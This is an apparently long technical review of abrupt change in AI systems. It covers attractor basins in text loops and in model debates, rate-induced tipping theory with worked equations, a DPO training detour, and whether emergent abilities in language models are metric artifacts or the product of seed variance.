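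Of the 200 runs, 56 (28%) jumped and ended outside their original cluster. Kaplanski reports about 36% for this broader measure, but 69 jumps could account for at most 34.5%. The stricter measure also depends on the clustering method. At 400 tokens, it is 10% with 4 clusters and 39.5% with a method that sets the number of clusters automatically. It is 27% when the original 12-cluster method is applied only to the latest output instead of the last 4,000 characters. It stays below half in every version, but the spread shows that the clusters correspond only loosely to basins.

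#### The effect of memory

These results come from loops that kept only the latest 12,000 characters. The inserted passage drops out of such a loop after 10 to 15 steps, and the run ends 14 steps after the insertion, so in many runs the passage was still in the context at the end or had only just left it. There is therefore little evidence that even the 16% that stayed in the new cluster would remain there without the passage.

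When Kaplanski let the loop keep its full history, more runs stayed away from their original cluster. The share reached half at about 400 tokens and leveled off at 75 to 80% from 1,500 tokens onward. At 1,500 tokens, 51% stayed in the same new cluster, with a 95% interval of 41 to 61%.

This is weaker evidence of basin crossing in one respect, although it looks stronger. The passage stays in the context, so it keeps influencing every later step. A loop with only one settled pattern for each history could behave the same way, just as x would stay at a new value if someone raised λ and left it there. To show that the loop crossed into another basin, an experiment would have to remove the passage and find that the new behavior continued for many more steps.

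#### Switching that only overwrites the state

In loops that replace the whole context at each step, nearly every run switched because the passage became the next state. In the example equation, this is like setting x to 1.5 and then reporting that it settled at +1. The result shows where that starting point leads, but not how large a push the old state could withstand.

The effect is weaker in loops that keep their transcript. When Kaplanski let the model see the passage without storing it, switching fell by 14 to 34 percentage points in these loops, compared with 60 to 80 points in the loops that replace their context. A stored passage keeps influencing the model and is also part of the text that the clustering measures.

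The content of the passage mattered too. In the main loop, passages unrelated to the text produced switching rates of only 22 to 26%, no higher than in undisturbed pairs. In a simulated dialogue between a user and an assistant, unrelated passages produced switching rates of 70% at 20 tokens and 58% at 400. If a barrier separated two basins, we would expect longer passages to cause more crossings. The dialogue results may instead reflect a high rate of ordinary divergence between runs, which would make them a poor measure of stability.

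### Conversations between copies of one model

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, looked for settled patterns without inserting anything. They had two copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics, such as school uniforms and the death penalty. One copy was told to support a position and the other to oppose it. The main results cover eight models: Claude Haiku, Claude Opus, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini Flash, Grok 4.1, Qwen 3.5 and Nemotron. Debates lasted 20 turns, except those between copies of Claude Opus, which lasted 10.

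An embedding model turned each reply into 384 numbers, and Ko and Geiping subtracted each topic's average so that differences in subject matter would not dominate. The debates started in a shared region of the embedding space and moved apart over the turns, with each model's final replies in a separate area. Ko and Geiping call these areas "attractor-like basins".

#### What the separation score measures

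To test whether the areas are distinct, Ko and Geiping compare each model A with its nearest neighbor B. They divide the average squared distance between A's final replies and B's by W(A), the average squared distance of A's final replies from their own center. The scores range from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping take any score above 1 to mean that the neighbor is farther away than the model's own spread.

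The formula cannot give a score below 1, however. If D is the distance between the two centers, the average squared distance between the groups equals W(A) + W(B) + D². The score is therefore

1 + (W(B) + D²) / W(A)

Two groups with the same center and the same spread would score 2. Nemotron, Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Opus, four of the eight models, score lower. The published figures imply that the center of Gemini Flash's replies lies 0.34 from the center of Nemotron's, while Nemotron's final replies typically lie 0.61 from their center. The score does not establish that the groups are separable, though they could be, because two widely spread groups in 384 dimensions can have nearby centers and hardly overlap.

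A better test is the *silhouette*, which compares each point's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group, on a scale from −1 to 1. Ko and Geiping calculated it after reducing the embeddings to two dimensions. Grouping the final replies by model gave 0.066, and grouping them by topic gave −0.032. Random relabeling almost never produced a value as high as 0.066 (p < 0.001). The model therefore influences where a debate ends, but the groups are only loosely separated.

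#### Attractor or habit of style

Ko and Geiping ran three controls to check whether the areas are artifacts of the setup. They repeated the conversations with both copies in a neutral role instead of on opposing sides, reran selected debates with three seeds, and analyzed the results with a second embedding model. The same broad pattern appeared each time, so the areas don't seem to depend on the assigned roles, the seed or the embedding model.

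None of these controls disturbs a conversation that has already settled. A model's final replies would also fall in a similar area every time if it wrote in its own style regardless of what came before. Claude Haiku, for example, comments on the conversation itself far more than the other models do, which could be a pattern that builds up during the exchange or simply how the model writes.

Two observations suggest that the exchange plays a part. The models' replies move apart over time rather than being distinct from the start. Across conversations, average agreement with the previous turn also rose from 0.28 in the early turns to 0.69 in the last few, on a scale from −1 to 1. A fixed style would not produce such a change by itself. But the influence of the shared opening may fade as the conversation grows, which would make differences in style more visible even without an attractor. Having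 the model write each reply from the opening alone would be one way to check, a comparison Kaplanski included for text loops.

If a single attractor drew in a model's conversations on every topic, their final replies should be more alike than their first ones. Between the first and final replies, the spread across topics fell by 40% for Gemini Flash, 37% for GPT-4o mini and 13% for Qwen 3.5. It grew for the other five models, reaching 2.6 times its original value for Claude Opus. These figures do not support a single attractor for most of the models, though each topic could still have its own, since the topic stays in the context throughout.

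Ko and Geiping also paired different models with each other. Almost every final reply lay partway between the model's usual area and its partner's. Averaged over topics and partners, GPT-4.1 nano moved 67% of the way toward its partner and Claude Haiku 27%. This shows that models influence each other, but it is not a basin crossing. The partner stays for the whole conversation, so the pair is a different system with its own update rule, and a model can shift gradually toward its partner without crossing a boundary.

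The areas in the original debates likewise belong to eight separate systems. Even if each one is an attractor, the study does not show that any single model has two attractors, whereas Jones proved that the continuous feedback loop does. One could test whether a model's usual area is an attractor by letting a different model take over one side for a few turns, then bringing the original back and seeing whether the conversation returns to that area.

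## When conditions change too fast to follow

An attractor can move while a control parameter changes, and the state then has to follow it. If the attractor moves too fast, the state can end up outside its basin, even though nothing pushed it and the attractor never disappeared. This is rate-induced tipping, or R-tipping, the third category in the classification that Ashwin and colleagues proposed for abrupt changes:

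| Category | Attractor of the frozen system | Why the state leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Bifurcation-induced (B-tipping) | Disappears or loses stability | A parameter passed a critical value |
| Noise-induced (N-tipping) | Still exists | Random disturbances carried the state away |
| Rate-induced (R-tipping) | Still exists, but has moved | The state could not keep up |

Feudel (2023), in *Rate-induced tipping in ecosystems and climate*, adds a fourth category, shock-induced tipping, for a single large push.

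Ashwin and colleagues produced their three categories of tipping in one simple model of a planet's average temperature. They got B-tipping by slowly reducing the sunlight, and N-tipping by adding noise with every parameter fixed. For R-tipping, they shifted two constants in the formula for reflected sunlight from one pair of values to another. When the rate constant for this shift was 0.18 per year, the temperature left the attractor for a while and returned. With the same start and end values but a rate constant of 0.19, it never returned.

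### A state that falls behind

The simplest example in their paper is

dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ, with λ rising at a constant speed r

With μ = 1 and λ held constant, the system has an attractor at x = −λ − 1 and a basin boundary at x = −λ + 1. These points are always 2 apart, and the attractor is equally stable at every λ, so the constant-λ system has no bifurcation at any λ. When λ rises at rate r, both points move down at speed r.

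Inside the basin, x falls fastest halfway between the attractor and the boundary, where dx/dt = −1. If the attractor keeps moving down faster than that, the state cannot keep up.

The details are easier to see in terms of y = x + λ, which gives the state's position relative to the moving attractor and boundary:

dy/dt = y² − μ + r

The attractor of the frozen system is now always at y = −1 and the boundary at y = 1. At r = 0.5, y settles at −0.71, so the state follows the attractor with a constant lag of 0.29. At r = 1.5, dy/dt is y² + 0.5, which is always positive, so y keeps rising. A state that starts on the attractor reaches the boundary after 2.7 time units, when λ has risen by about 4. The state returns to the attractor if λ stops rising before then, but if λ stops later, x grows without limit because this equation has no second attractor.

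The required rise in λ depends on the speed:

| Speed r | Time until the state meets the boundary | Rise in λ by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 29.4 | 29.7 |
| 1.1 | 8.0 | 8.8 |
| 1.5 | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 2.1 |

If the system starts at the attractor, a change in λ of 2 or less never causes tipping, even if it is instantaneous, because the boundary is a distance of 2 from the attractor.

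O'Keeffe and Wieczorek (2019), in *Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems*, turn this observation into a test that needs only the frozen system. They call an attractor *basin unstable* on a path of parameter values if its position at one point on the path lies outside its basin at another. Basin instability is sufficient for R-tipping to be possible. In systems with one variable it is also necessary, but with more variables R-tipping can happen without it.

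Their model of plants and herbivores meets the condition. In two runs, the plants' maximum growth rate rises from 0.75 to 1.35 per day, twice as fast in one run as in the other. In the slower run, the herbivores multiply quickly enough to keep the plants in check. In the faster run, the plants outgrow them, and since these herbivores do badly in dense vegetation, their population collapses. The attractor with a healthy herbivore population remains stable throughout both runs.

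The earlier example equation, dx/dt = λ + x − x³, doesn't meet the condition. While λ is between −0.385 and 0.385, the lower attractor stays between −1.15 and −0.58, and the boundary is always above −0.58. However fast λ changes within this range, a state that starts on the lower attractor stays below the boundary. A quick change in some setting before a jump is therefore weak evidence of R-tipping, because the attractor must also have moved far enough.

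### The same event as a fold

In the equation for y, the attractor at −√(μ − r) and the boundary at √(μ − r) meet in a fold at r = μ. Someone who works with y instead of x could therefore describe the loss of the state as an ordinary bifurcation.

*Rethinking the Definition of Rate-Induced Tipping* (Hoyer-Leitzel and Nadeau, 2021) gives an example with two attractors, at rt − 1 and rt + 1, that move up together at speed r. In coordinates that move with them, the system becomes dy/dt = −r + y − y³, which is the earlier example equation with −r in place of λ. The upper attractor in these coordinates therefore disappears when r exceeds 0.385, and a state that was following it drops to the lower one.

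Ashwin and colleagues argue that such cases should not count as B-tipping. The speed r is constant during a run, and the bifurcation is in "the ability to track" the attractor, not in the attractor itself. The distinction matters for repair because stopping the parameter change and pushing the state back into the basin is enough after R-tipping but not after a fold.

The moving coordinates explain why slow recovery, a warning sign of a fold, can also appear before R-tipping. In the worked example, small disturbances to y shrink at a rate of 2√(μ − r). With μ = 1, this rate is 2 at any constant λ, but it falls to 1.4 at r = 0.5 and 0.2 at r = 0.99. Slow recovery during a parameter change therefore does not prove that the frozen system is close to a bifurcation. Moving coordinates reduce the problem to a fold when λ changes at a constant rate, but usually not when the rate varies.

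### How later papers define it

Ashwin and colleagues first defined R-tipping as the state getting farther from the moving attractor than a chosen radius. But the state can lag that far behind without changing abruptly. Hoyer-Leitzel and Nadeau give the example dx/dt = −(x − e^(rt)), whose frozen attractor is at e^(rt). Every solution approaches e^(rt)/(1 + r), so its distance from the attractor grows forever, but its behavior never changes abruptly, however fast the attractor moves.

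Wieczorek and colleagues instead consider parameters that eventually level off, and ask whether the state then reaches the attractor it was following. This avoids choosing a radius, but it doesn't suit the worked example, where λ never levels off. The lag there never shrinks to zero, so extending the definition literally would count even r = 0.5 as tipping.

Hoyer-Leitzel and Nadeau therefore leave the frozen attractor out of their definition. They use a *pullback attractor*, a path to which all nearby states that started long ago have converged by now. R-tipping happens at the speed of change at which this path stops attracting nearby states in the future. In the worked example that speed is r = μ, the correct value. For systems with one variable and a parameter that levels off, the new definition agrees with the older one under standard assumptions. When the paper appeared, it was an open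 question whether they also agree in systems with more variables.

Definitions also differ on how to classify a state that leaves and later comes back. Wieczorek and colleagues call this reversible R-tipping. *Fractals in rate-induced tipping* (2026) classifies runs only by their final state, so it counts such a run as successful tracking.

Börner and Dijkstra, in *To tip or not to tip*, a preprint from June 2026, propose a general definition of tipping as a persistent nonlinear transition driven by a self-amplifying feedback. To test for it, they fit a model in which the system responds linearly, with some delay, to the changing conditions. The model has to fit before the transition, fail persistently afterwards, and fit again once the researcher adjusts it to the new regime. The researcher also has to identify a feedback that explains the deviation. In one demonstration, a parameter rises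 from 0 to 0.7, well short of a fold at 1. The system tips when the rise takes a seventh of the run but not when it takes a fifth.

This test can show that a jump is more than a delayed linear response, but it does not identify the mechanism. The definition deliberately covers bifurcations, noise and rate effects, and can include a system with only one attractor that responds steeply to a parameter. The result also depends on the linear model. When Börner and Dijkstra applied the test to simulations of an Atlantic current system, it classified all four scenarios correctly with a linear model that oscillated over centuries, but not with one that oscillated over decades.

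They also write that bifurcation-, noise- and rate-induced tipping all require several stable states. For rate-induced tipping, this contradicts Feudel as well as Ashwin and colleagues, who constructed a system with a single attractor that every state eventually reaches if conditions stay constant. When the system's parameter changes too fast, the state still makes a large excursion from the attractor.

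The definition by Wieczorek and colleagues is the easiest to apply to most AI experiments, because the settings usually stop changing at some point. A researcher can then hold them constant and check whether the system settles into the same behavior after a fast change as after a slow one.

### No demonstration found in a trained model

A limited search of preprints from 2025 onward found no demonstration of R-tipping in a trained AI model, though one may exist. The closest papers are about something else.

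*A ghost mechanism* (2025) derives a critical learning rate above which recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, fail to learn. This "rate" is the fixed size of each training step, not the speed at which a control parameter changes. Farid describes another result about step size, in which the boundary between sizes that train a small network and sizes that make it diverge still looks jagged when magnified 25 times. *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (2026) calculates when a simplified language model switches from one kind of output to another, but its criterion does not include the speed of a parameter change. *Position* (2026), a paper on time-series modeling, discusses R-tipping as something that AI models might learn to predict in other systems.

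The theory extends to training, which proceeds in discrete steps. *Koopman early warning signals for bifurcation and rate-induced tipping* (2026) describes R-tipping in such systems. At each step, the system moves part of the way to the attractor, while the changing parameter moves the attractor again. Suppose that each training step closes 1% of the gap between a weight and the value that minimizes the loss. If a changing coefficient moves that value by a distance d per step, the weight will eventually trail it by 100d. This lag leads to tipping only if it puts the weight in another basin. Otherwise, the weight catches up once the coefficient stops changing.

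### A detour during preference training

An experiment in *The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026) could easily be mistaken for evidence of such an effect. Pollanen fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favor the one people preferred. A coefficient β affects how strongly the model follows these preferences and how close it stays to the original model. Pollanen treats a larger β as stronger pressure from the preferences, although in the usual derivation of DPO a larger β keeps the model closer to the original. The comparison below does not depend on which reading is right.

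Pollanen trained one group of models at β = 0.01 for 200 steps, and another at β = 0.02 for 200 steps and then at 0.01 for another 200. Pollanen used five seeds and scored each model by how much more probable it made correct answers than incorrect ones, on a logarithmic scale. A positive score means the model made the correct answers more probable.

| Test | β = 0.01 throughout | After the detour | p-value |
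|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | +0.29 | −0.12 | 0.032 |
| Output format | −0.76 | −1.02 | 0.021 |
| Resisting false claims | −0.75 | −1.71 | 0.109 |

The detour lowered the reported scores in all five seeds. The evidence is still weak, because the three tests contain only three, four and two questions. A rank-based test of the logic result gives p = 0.0625, the lowest value possible with five pairs.

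Pollanen points out that both groups ended at the same β and took the same tests, so the models themselves must differ. That is a fair argument against a pure metric artifact, and it shows path dependence in that the final β alone does not determine the result. But it does not show a rate effect, because the experiment never varied how fast β changed. β stayed constant in the first group and changed in a single jump in the second.

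The second group also had twice as many training steps, and only that group trained at β = 0.02. Pollanen reports no runs of 400 steps at β = 0.01, so the extra training alone may have lowered the scores.

The result may not require two attractors. Börner and Dijkstra note that a linear system, which cannot tip, can appear to have memory if conditions change faster than it can respond. If the effect of training at β = 0.02 faded by a factor of e every 200 steps, 37% of it would remain at the end of the second path. The 200 steps at the final β are too few to distinguish a permanent loss from a slow recovery, although Pollanen calls the result hysteresis and describes the loss as persistent.

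### Varying only the speed

Pollanen's detour already contains the fastest possible change in β, a jump from 0.02 to 0.01. A test for R-tipping would also need runs in which β falls slowly over the same range. All runs should start from the same checkpoint, taken once the scores have settled at β = 0.02, and use the same seeds and a constant learning rate.

Changing β more slowly also means spending more steps at each value. One way to keep the number of steps equal is to compare a single slow sweep with three fast ones. In the slow run, β falls from 0.02 to 0.01 over 1,200 steps. In the fast run, it falls over 400 steps, rises back over 400 and falls again over 400. Both runs have the same start, end and number of steps at each value of β, but β changes three times as fast in the second.

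The worked example suggests that this design can detect R-tipping. If λ rises by 5 in a single sweep over 10 time units, r is 0.5 and the state keeps up. With three such sweeps in the same 10 time units, r is 1.5 and the system tips during the first sweep.

The fast run also reverses direction twice, which could itself affect the score. A second comparison avoids this by using two runs that each have a single fast decrease in β and as many total steps as the slow run. One spends the extra steps at β = 0.02 before the decrease, and the other spends them at β = 0.01 afterwards. If only exposure matters, and a higher β has a steady effect in one direction, one run should score higher than the slow run and the other lower. A speed effect should move both scores in the same direction.

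Researchers need to make two more checks before calling a difference R-tipping. First, they have to continue all runs at β = 0.01 until the scores stop changing, so that any lag has time to disappear. Second, they have to show that the original attractor exists over the whole range of β. To do this, they can take checkpoints from the slow run, hold β at its value at each checkpoint, and train further. The behavior should stay where it is and recover from small disturbances to the weights. Without this second check, a bifurcation could explain the difference, since Ashwin and colleagues note that a fast enough change can sometimes prevent B-tipping.

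If the fast runs then settle somewhere else and the slow runs do not, there should be a critical speed in between. With plain gradient descent and small steps, halving the learning rate should roughly halve this speed, because the weights respond half as fast.

Jones's feedback loop would be an easier place to start, because a researcher can compute its attractors at each steering strength. If a cycle stays stable between two strengths, but its position at the first lies outside its basin at the second, the loop should leave the cycle when the strength changes suddenly from the first to the second. If the strength changes slowly enough, the loop should stay on the cycle.

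## Apparent jumps in ability as language models grow

The best-known reports of abrupt change in language models come from comparing models of different sizes. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. They plotted published test scores against the amount of computation used in training. On dozens of tests, scores stayed near chance over a wide range of scale and then rose steeply. Wei, Tay and colleagues described this pattern as a phase transition, a term from physics for changes such as freezing.

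On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, every version of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion weights scored close to zero, as did every version of Google's LaMDA with fewer than 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion weights or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better. These models are now several generations old.

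Every point on such a plot is a separately trained model, and the size at which an ability appeared varied between model families. On 14 tests, the largest GPT-3 (175 billion weights) and LaMDA (137 billion) scored near chance, but a version of Google's PaLM with only 62 billion weights did better. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM's training data and architecture may explain this. If a critical size exists, it therefore depends on how the model is built as well as on the ability.

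Wei and colleagues also suggested that the scoring might create the jump, a suspicion that later dominated the debate. For six tests, they calculated the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct answer. This loss improved even among small models whose scores stayed flat. They still considered scoring an incomplete explanation at best, because the same jumps appeared on classification tests, which don't require a model to get a long answer entirely right.

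### From smooth improvement to a sudden score

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps are metric artifacts. Their argument starts from the observation that a model's average loss per token falls smoothly as the model grows. They illustrate this with a power law, which can be written as

ℓ(N) = (c/N)^a

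Here N is the number of weights, and a and c are positive constants. Since ℓ is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct token, that probability is p = e^(−ℓ), which also changes smoothly. An exact-match test, however, gives credit only if every token of the answer is correct. If errors in different tokens are independent, the probability of getting all K tokens right is

p^K = e^(−Kℓ)

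For a ten-token answer, this gives:

| Probability that each token is correct | Average number of wrong tokens | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

When accuracy per token rises from 0.8 to 0.95, an increase of less than a fifth, the share of fully correct answers grows more than fivefold. The average number of wrong tokens falls steadily over the same range, so someone who counts wrong tokens sees no jump.

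Under this formula, a longer answer moves the whole curve to the right on a plot with a logarithmic size axis, without making it steeper. Multiplying the answer length K by ten has the same effect on Kℓ as dividing N by 10^(1/a). If a = 0.5, a model must be 100 times larger to reach a given score on a ten-token test than on a one-token test. Small models then seem to lack the ability entirely, and the rise appears among the few largest ones.

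That rise still spans a wide range of model sizes. To go from 10% to 90%, the loss has to fall by a factor of 22, which at a = 0.5 takes a model about 480 times as large. With this exponent, exact-match scoring alone produces a late but gradual rise, so an apparent jump must have some additional cause.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that token errors are not really independent, and the distortion from exact match depends on how the errors are distributed. If each token in a ten-token answer is correct with probability 0.9 and errors are independent, 35% of answers are fully correct. If all the errors fall in the same tenth of the answers, 90% are fully correct, so exact match equals accuracy per token.

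Multiple-choice tests distort results in a different way. A question counts as correct if the model gives the right option the highest probability, so with two options, raising that probability from 0.49 to 0.51 turns a wrong answer into a correct one. But a test score is an average over many questions. It jumps only if many of them cross this threshold at about the same model size, and the scoring rule does not explain why they would.

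### Small tests and missing sizes

A small test can hide early progress. A model that gets half of its tokens right correctly answers about one in 1,000 ten-token questions. On a test with 100 such questions, it has a 91% chance of scoring zero. The test would need about 3,000 questions to have a 95% chance of recording at least one correct answer.

Large gaps between model sizes can then make a climb look sudden. The GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and colleagues could query had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion weights, so the last step is a 26-fold increase. With a = 0.5 in the formula above, the score on a ten-token test would rise from 10% to 64% over this step, with no measurement in between.

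Researchers may also find jumps because they check so many combinations of task, metric and model family. BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and results for about 10 model families. That makes about 88,000 combinations, although Schaeffer and colleagues put the total at about a million. Some of these would show a jump by chance even if no model gained an ability suddenly.

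### Scoring the same answers twice

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on the GPT-3 family with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. They kept the models' answers fixed and changed only how they scored them. Exact-match accuracy rose abruptly with model size for answers of four or five digits, while the *token edit distance*, the number of tokens one has to add, delete or replace to correct an answer, improved smoothly. When they generated more test questions, they found that even the smallest models had an exact-match accuracy above chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^K predicts, so treating token errors as independent seems to be a reasonable approximation here.

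This is good evidence of a metric artifact, because both scores were computed from the same model answers. If those answers had changed abruptly in every respect, both scores should have jumped.

The evidence from other models is less direct because the researchers had to rely mostly on published scores. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei annotated in BIG-Bench appeared under just two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade. This concentration is meaningful because BIG-Bench also uses other metrics, often several for the same task.

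Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps on purpose. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct images, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images with an error below a chosen cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. This shows that a metric can produce such a jump, but not that it produced any particular jump in a language model. Schaeffer and colleagues state that they don't claim language models cannot have emergent abilities.

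### A bend that continuous scores do not remove

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared ability with pre-training loss instead of model size. Pre-training loss is the average loss per token on the general text used in the main phase of training. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens and tested checkpoints saved during training.

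On eight of twelve tests, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of a set of math word problems), scores stayed near chance until the loss reached about 2.2, then climbed gradually. Models of different sizes scored about the same at equal loss. Another 28 models, with at most 6 billion weights and 500 billion training tokens, stayed close to chance on all four tests. An apparent size threshold may therefore just be the size at which a model family, with its usual amount of training, reaches a low enough loss.

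Du and colleagues also used two continuous scores for MMLU and C-Eval. The probability of the correct option was flat at first and began to rise at about the same loss as accuracy did. The *Brier score*, which adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the truth, was harder to interpret because it improved before that point.

Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score to show that some of LaMDA's jumps disappear under a continuous metric. Du and colleagues object that the Brier score can improve without any gain in ability. On four-option questions whose correct answers are evenly distributed, a model that always puts all its probability on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75, which is much better, even though it is no better at identifying the correct answers. Du and colleagues suspect that the published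 LaMDA scores were divided by the number of options. If so, only the largest LaMDA model did better than uniform guessing on the four tasks shown.

This objection is convincing, because a smooth curve is evidence against a jump only if it measures the ability in question. But the objection also applies to the probability of the correct option. A small model may learn many of the facts in MMLU before it learns to connect an answer with its letter, and until then its probability for the correct letter would stay at 25%. This score could therefore miss gradual progress even though it is continuous. Du and colleagues scored the math problems only by exact match, so the argument about long answers still applies to those results.

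### Whether a bend shows a bifurcation

Du and colleagues summarize their finding with a formula in which performance is zero above a critical loss and a function of the loss below it. Such a curve can be continuous, with a corner at the critical value. Some bifurcations produce exactly this shape. Consider

dx/dt = μx − x², with x never negative

When μ is below 0, the attractor is at x = 0. When μ is above 0, that point repels and the attractor is at x = μ, a change called a transcritical bifurcation. As μ increases, the settled value therefore stays at 0 until μ = 0, then rises in a straight line.

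A system without any bifurcation can produce almost the same curve:

dx/dt = s·ln(1 + e^(μ/s)) − x

This system has one attractor for every μ, and the attractor is always equally stable. If s = 0.02, its settled value never differs from that of the first system by more than 0.014. This second system is a steep crossover with a rounded corner. The two systems differ in how they recover from a small disturbance, which a plot of settled values does not show. In the first, recovery keeps slowing as μ approaches 0, while in the second it takes the same time at every μ.

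A more basic problem with reading the bend at 2.2 as a bifurcation is that pre-training loss is not a control parameter. For a given body of text, the loss depends entirely on the weights, which are the state of the training system. The plot shows two measurements of the same changing weights, and it can bend without any attractor appearing or vanishing.

The overlap between model sizes suggests only one typical score at each loss. However, Du and colleagues trained each of the three large models once, so they could have missed a second outcome that only some runs reach.

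### Many training runs at one size

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) looked for such outcomes by training small networks with different seeds, with 200 runs per size for an addition task and 250 for a counting task. The addition networks learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. The counting networks learned to count from one number to another in up to 30 steps and then had to produce sequences of 60.

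At many sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one with low accuracy on the longer problems and one with high, so the choice of seed could determine the shape of the whole scaling curve. In the counting task, networks trained with seed 93 improved abruptly at one size, while those trained with seed 205 improved steadily with the same data and settings. Each curve is effectively a series of separate draws, even when every size uses the same seed, because the starting weights a seed produces for a small network have no meaningful relation to those it produces for a larger one.

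Variation between training runs can create apparent jumps. Suppose 45% of runs succeed at one model size and 55% at the next size up. Someone who trains a single model at each size has about a 30% chance of seeing failure then success, a 20% chance of seeing success then failure, and a 50% chance of seeing no change. If successful runs average 90% accuracy and failed runs average 5%, the average over all runs rises only from 43% to 52%, while the most common result rises from about 5% to about 90%.

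The addition results follow this pattern. The most common accuracy jumped at a certain size, but the share of runs above 20% accuracy mostly rose gradually, as did the average accuracy of those runs. The one exception was a sharper change between networks with two and three layers.

Chance can even make larger models look worse. In the counting task, average accuracy first fell and then rose as the networks got wider, because the probability of a successful run, one above 50% accuracy, fell and then recovered. Average accuracy among the successful runs improved throughout.

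#### A cheaper experiment with larger models

Training a large language model hundreds of times would be far too expensive. Zhao and colleagues instead took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, replaced the weights in the final attention layer and the output layer with random values, and trained each whole model further on a mix of news text and MMLU questions. Each seed gave a different set of random values.

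| Model | Share of MMLU questions in the training data | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 5% | Near 0% in most runs |
| 0.5 billion | 10% | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% or more |
| 0.5 billion | Above 20% | Around 25% or more in all runs |
| 1.5 billion | 10% | Around 25% or more in all runs |

The two clusters mainly reflect whether a model answers in the right format. A model that always names one of the four options gets about 25% by guessing, so a score near 0% means it does not give a valid answer. The jump from 0% to 25% is a real change in behavior but not a sudden gain in knowledge.

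The comparison between the two model sizes is less certain. The smaller model trained for two passes through the data and the larger one for five, so the extra training may account for part of the difference. The main text reports 80 runs for each mixture, but an appendix gives only 20 for the larger model. With 20 runs, a cluster of failed runs making up as much as 14% of the total could go unseen. All runs of each size started from the same pretrained model, so the experiment measures how reliably a model relearns a skill, which may differ from how reliably it learns the skill the first time.

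### Clusters under a continuous loss

If the clusters existed only because exact match allows no partial credit, they should merge under a continuous score. For addition, the clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues took the largest loss on any token in each answer and averaged it over all answers. They also remained for the 0.5-billion-weight Qwen model with 10% MMLU questions, scored by average loss on the correct answers. A dip test on those scores, which measures how far a distribution is from the nearest one with a single peak, gave p < 0.001. The loss also revealed clusters among low-scoring runs that accuracy had lumped together.

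By contrast, the distribution of the models' loss on their training text had a single smooth peak across the 80 seeds. The clusters were therefore specific to the tested skill and did not come from some runs training better overall.

These results rule out a simple cutoff in the scoring as the only cause, but a continuous score can also create clusters if it is steep enough. Suppose the log-odds of a correct answer, ln(p/(1 − p)), are normally distributed across runs with a mean of zero. If the standard deviation is above √2, or about 1.4, the distribution of p has two peaks. At a standard deviation of 3, these peaks are very close to 0 and 1, although the distribution of the log-odds still has only one. A logarithmic loss can have two peaks for the same reason. The dip test shows that the measured losses have more than one peak, but not that the models learned two distinct procedures.

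The case for distinct procedures is stronger in a third experiment, in which networks learned to turn English statements into questions. The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, so "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" becomes "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A simpler but wrong rule moves the first auxiliary verb, here "doesn't". All the questions in the training data fit both rules, and the test used only sentences where the rules give different results.

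Zhao and colleagues trained 80 networks per setting. With three layers, accuracy formed one cluster around 70%, which suggests that the networks applied neither the right rule nor the wrong one consistently. With six layers, most networks scored 100%, as expected from always applying the right rule, and some scored 0%, as expected from always applying the wrong one. Adding layers made the networks more consistent, but some still learned the wrong rule.

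### A possible minimum capacity

The share of successful runs mostly grows gradually, but the cluster of successful runs appears abruptly. In the smallest addition networks, every run failed. Highly successful runs first appeared at three layers when the width was fixed, and at a width of two attention heads when the depth was fixed. Attention heads are the units that let a network combine information from different positions. Zhao and colleagues interpret the size at which these runs first appear as the minimum capacity for the task. It is well below the size at which most runs succeed, so a curve based on one run per size would usually put the threshold too high.

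The counting task supports the idea of a minimum depth. Single-layer networks were almost perfect at the lengths they had trained on, but all of them failed on longer sequences at every width tested. A possible reason, suggested earlier by Wei and colleagues, is that a task requiring a certain number of sequential steps may need a network with at least about that many layers.

The change could be less abrupt than the evidence suggests. Networks have a whole number of layers, so there is no network between two and three layers to test for an intermediate result. With 200 runs at each size, a success rate of up to 1.5% could produce no successes. Even if every run fails, suitable weights may exist that the training procedure did not find.

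### Which explanation fits which jump

GPT-3's jump in arithmetic is mostly a metric artifact, made more striking by a small test and large gaps between model sizes. The main evidence is that the same answers improved smoothly when scored differently. Chance differences between training runs may also have contributed, but checking this would require training models of GPT-3's size many times.

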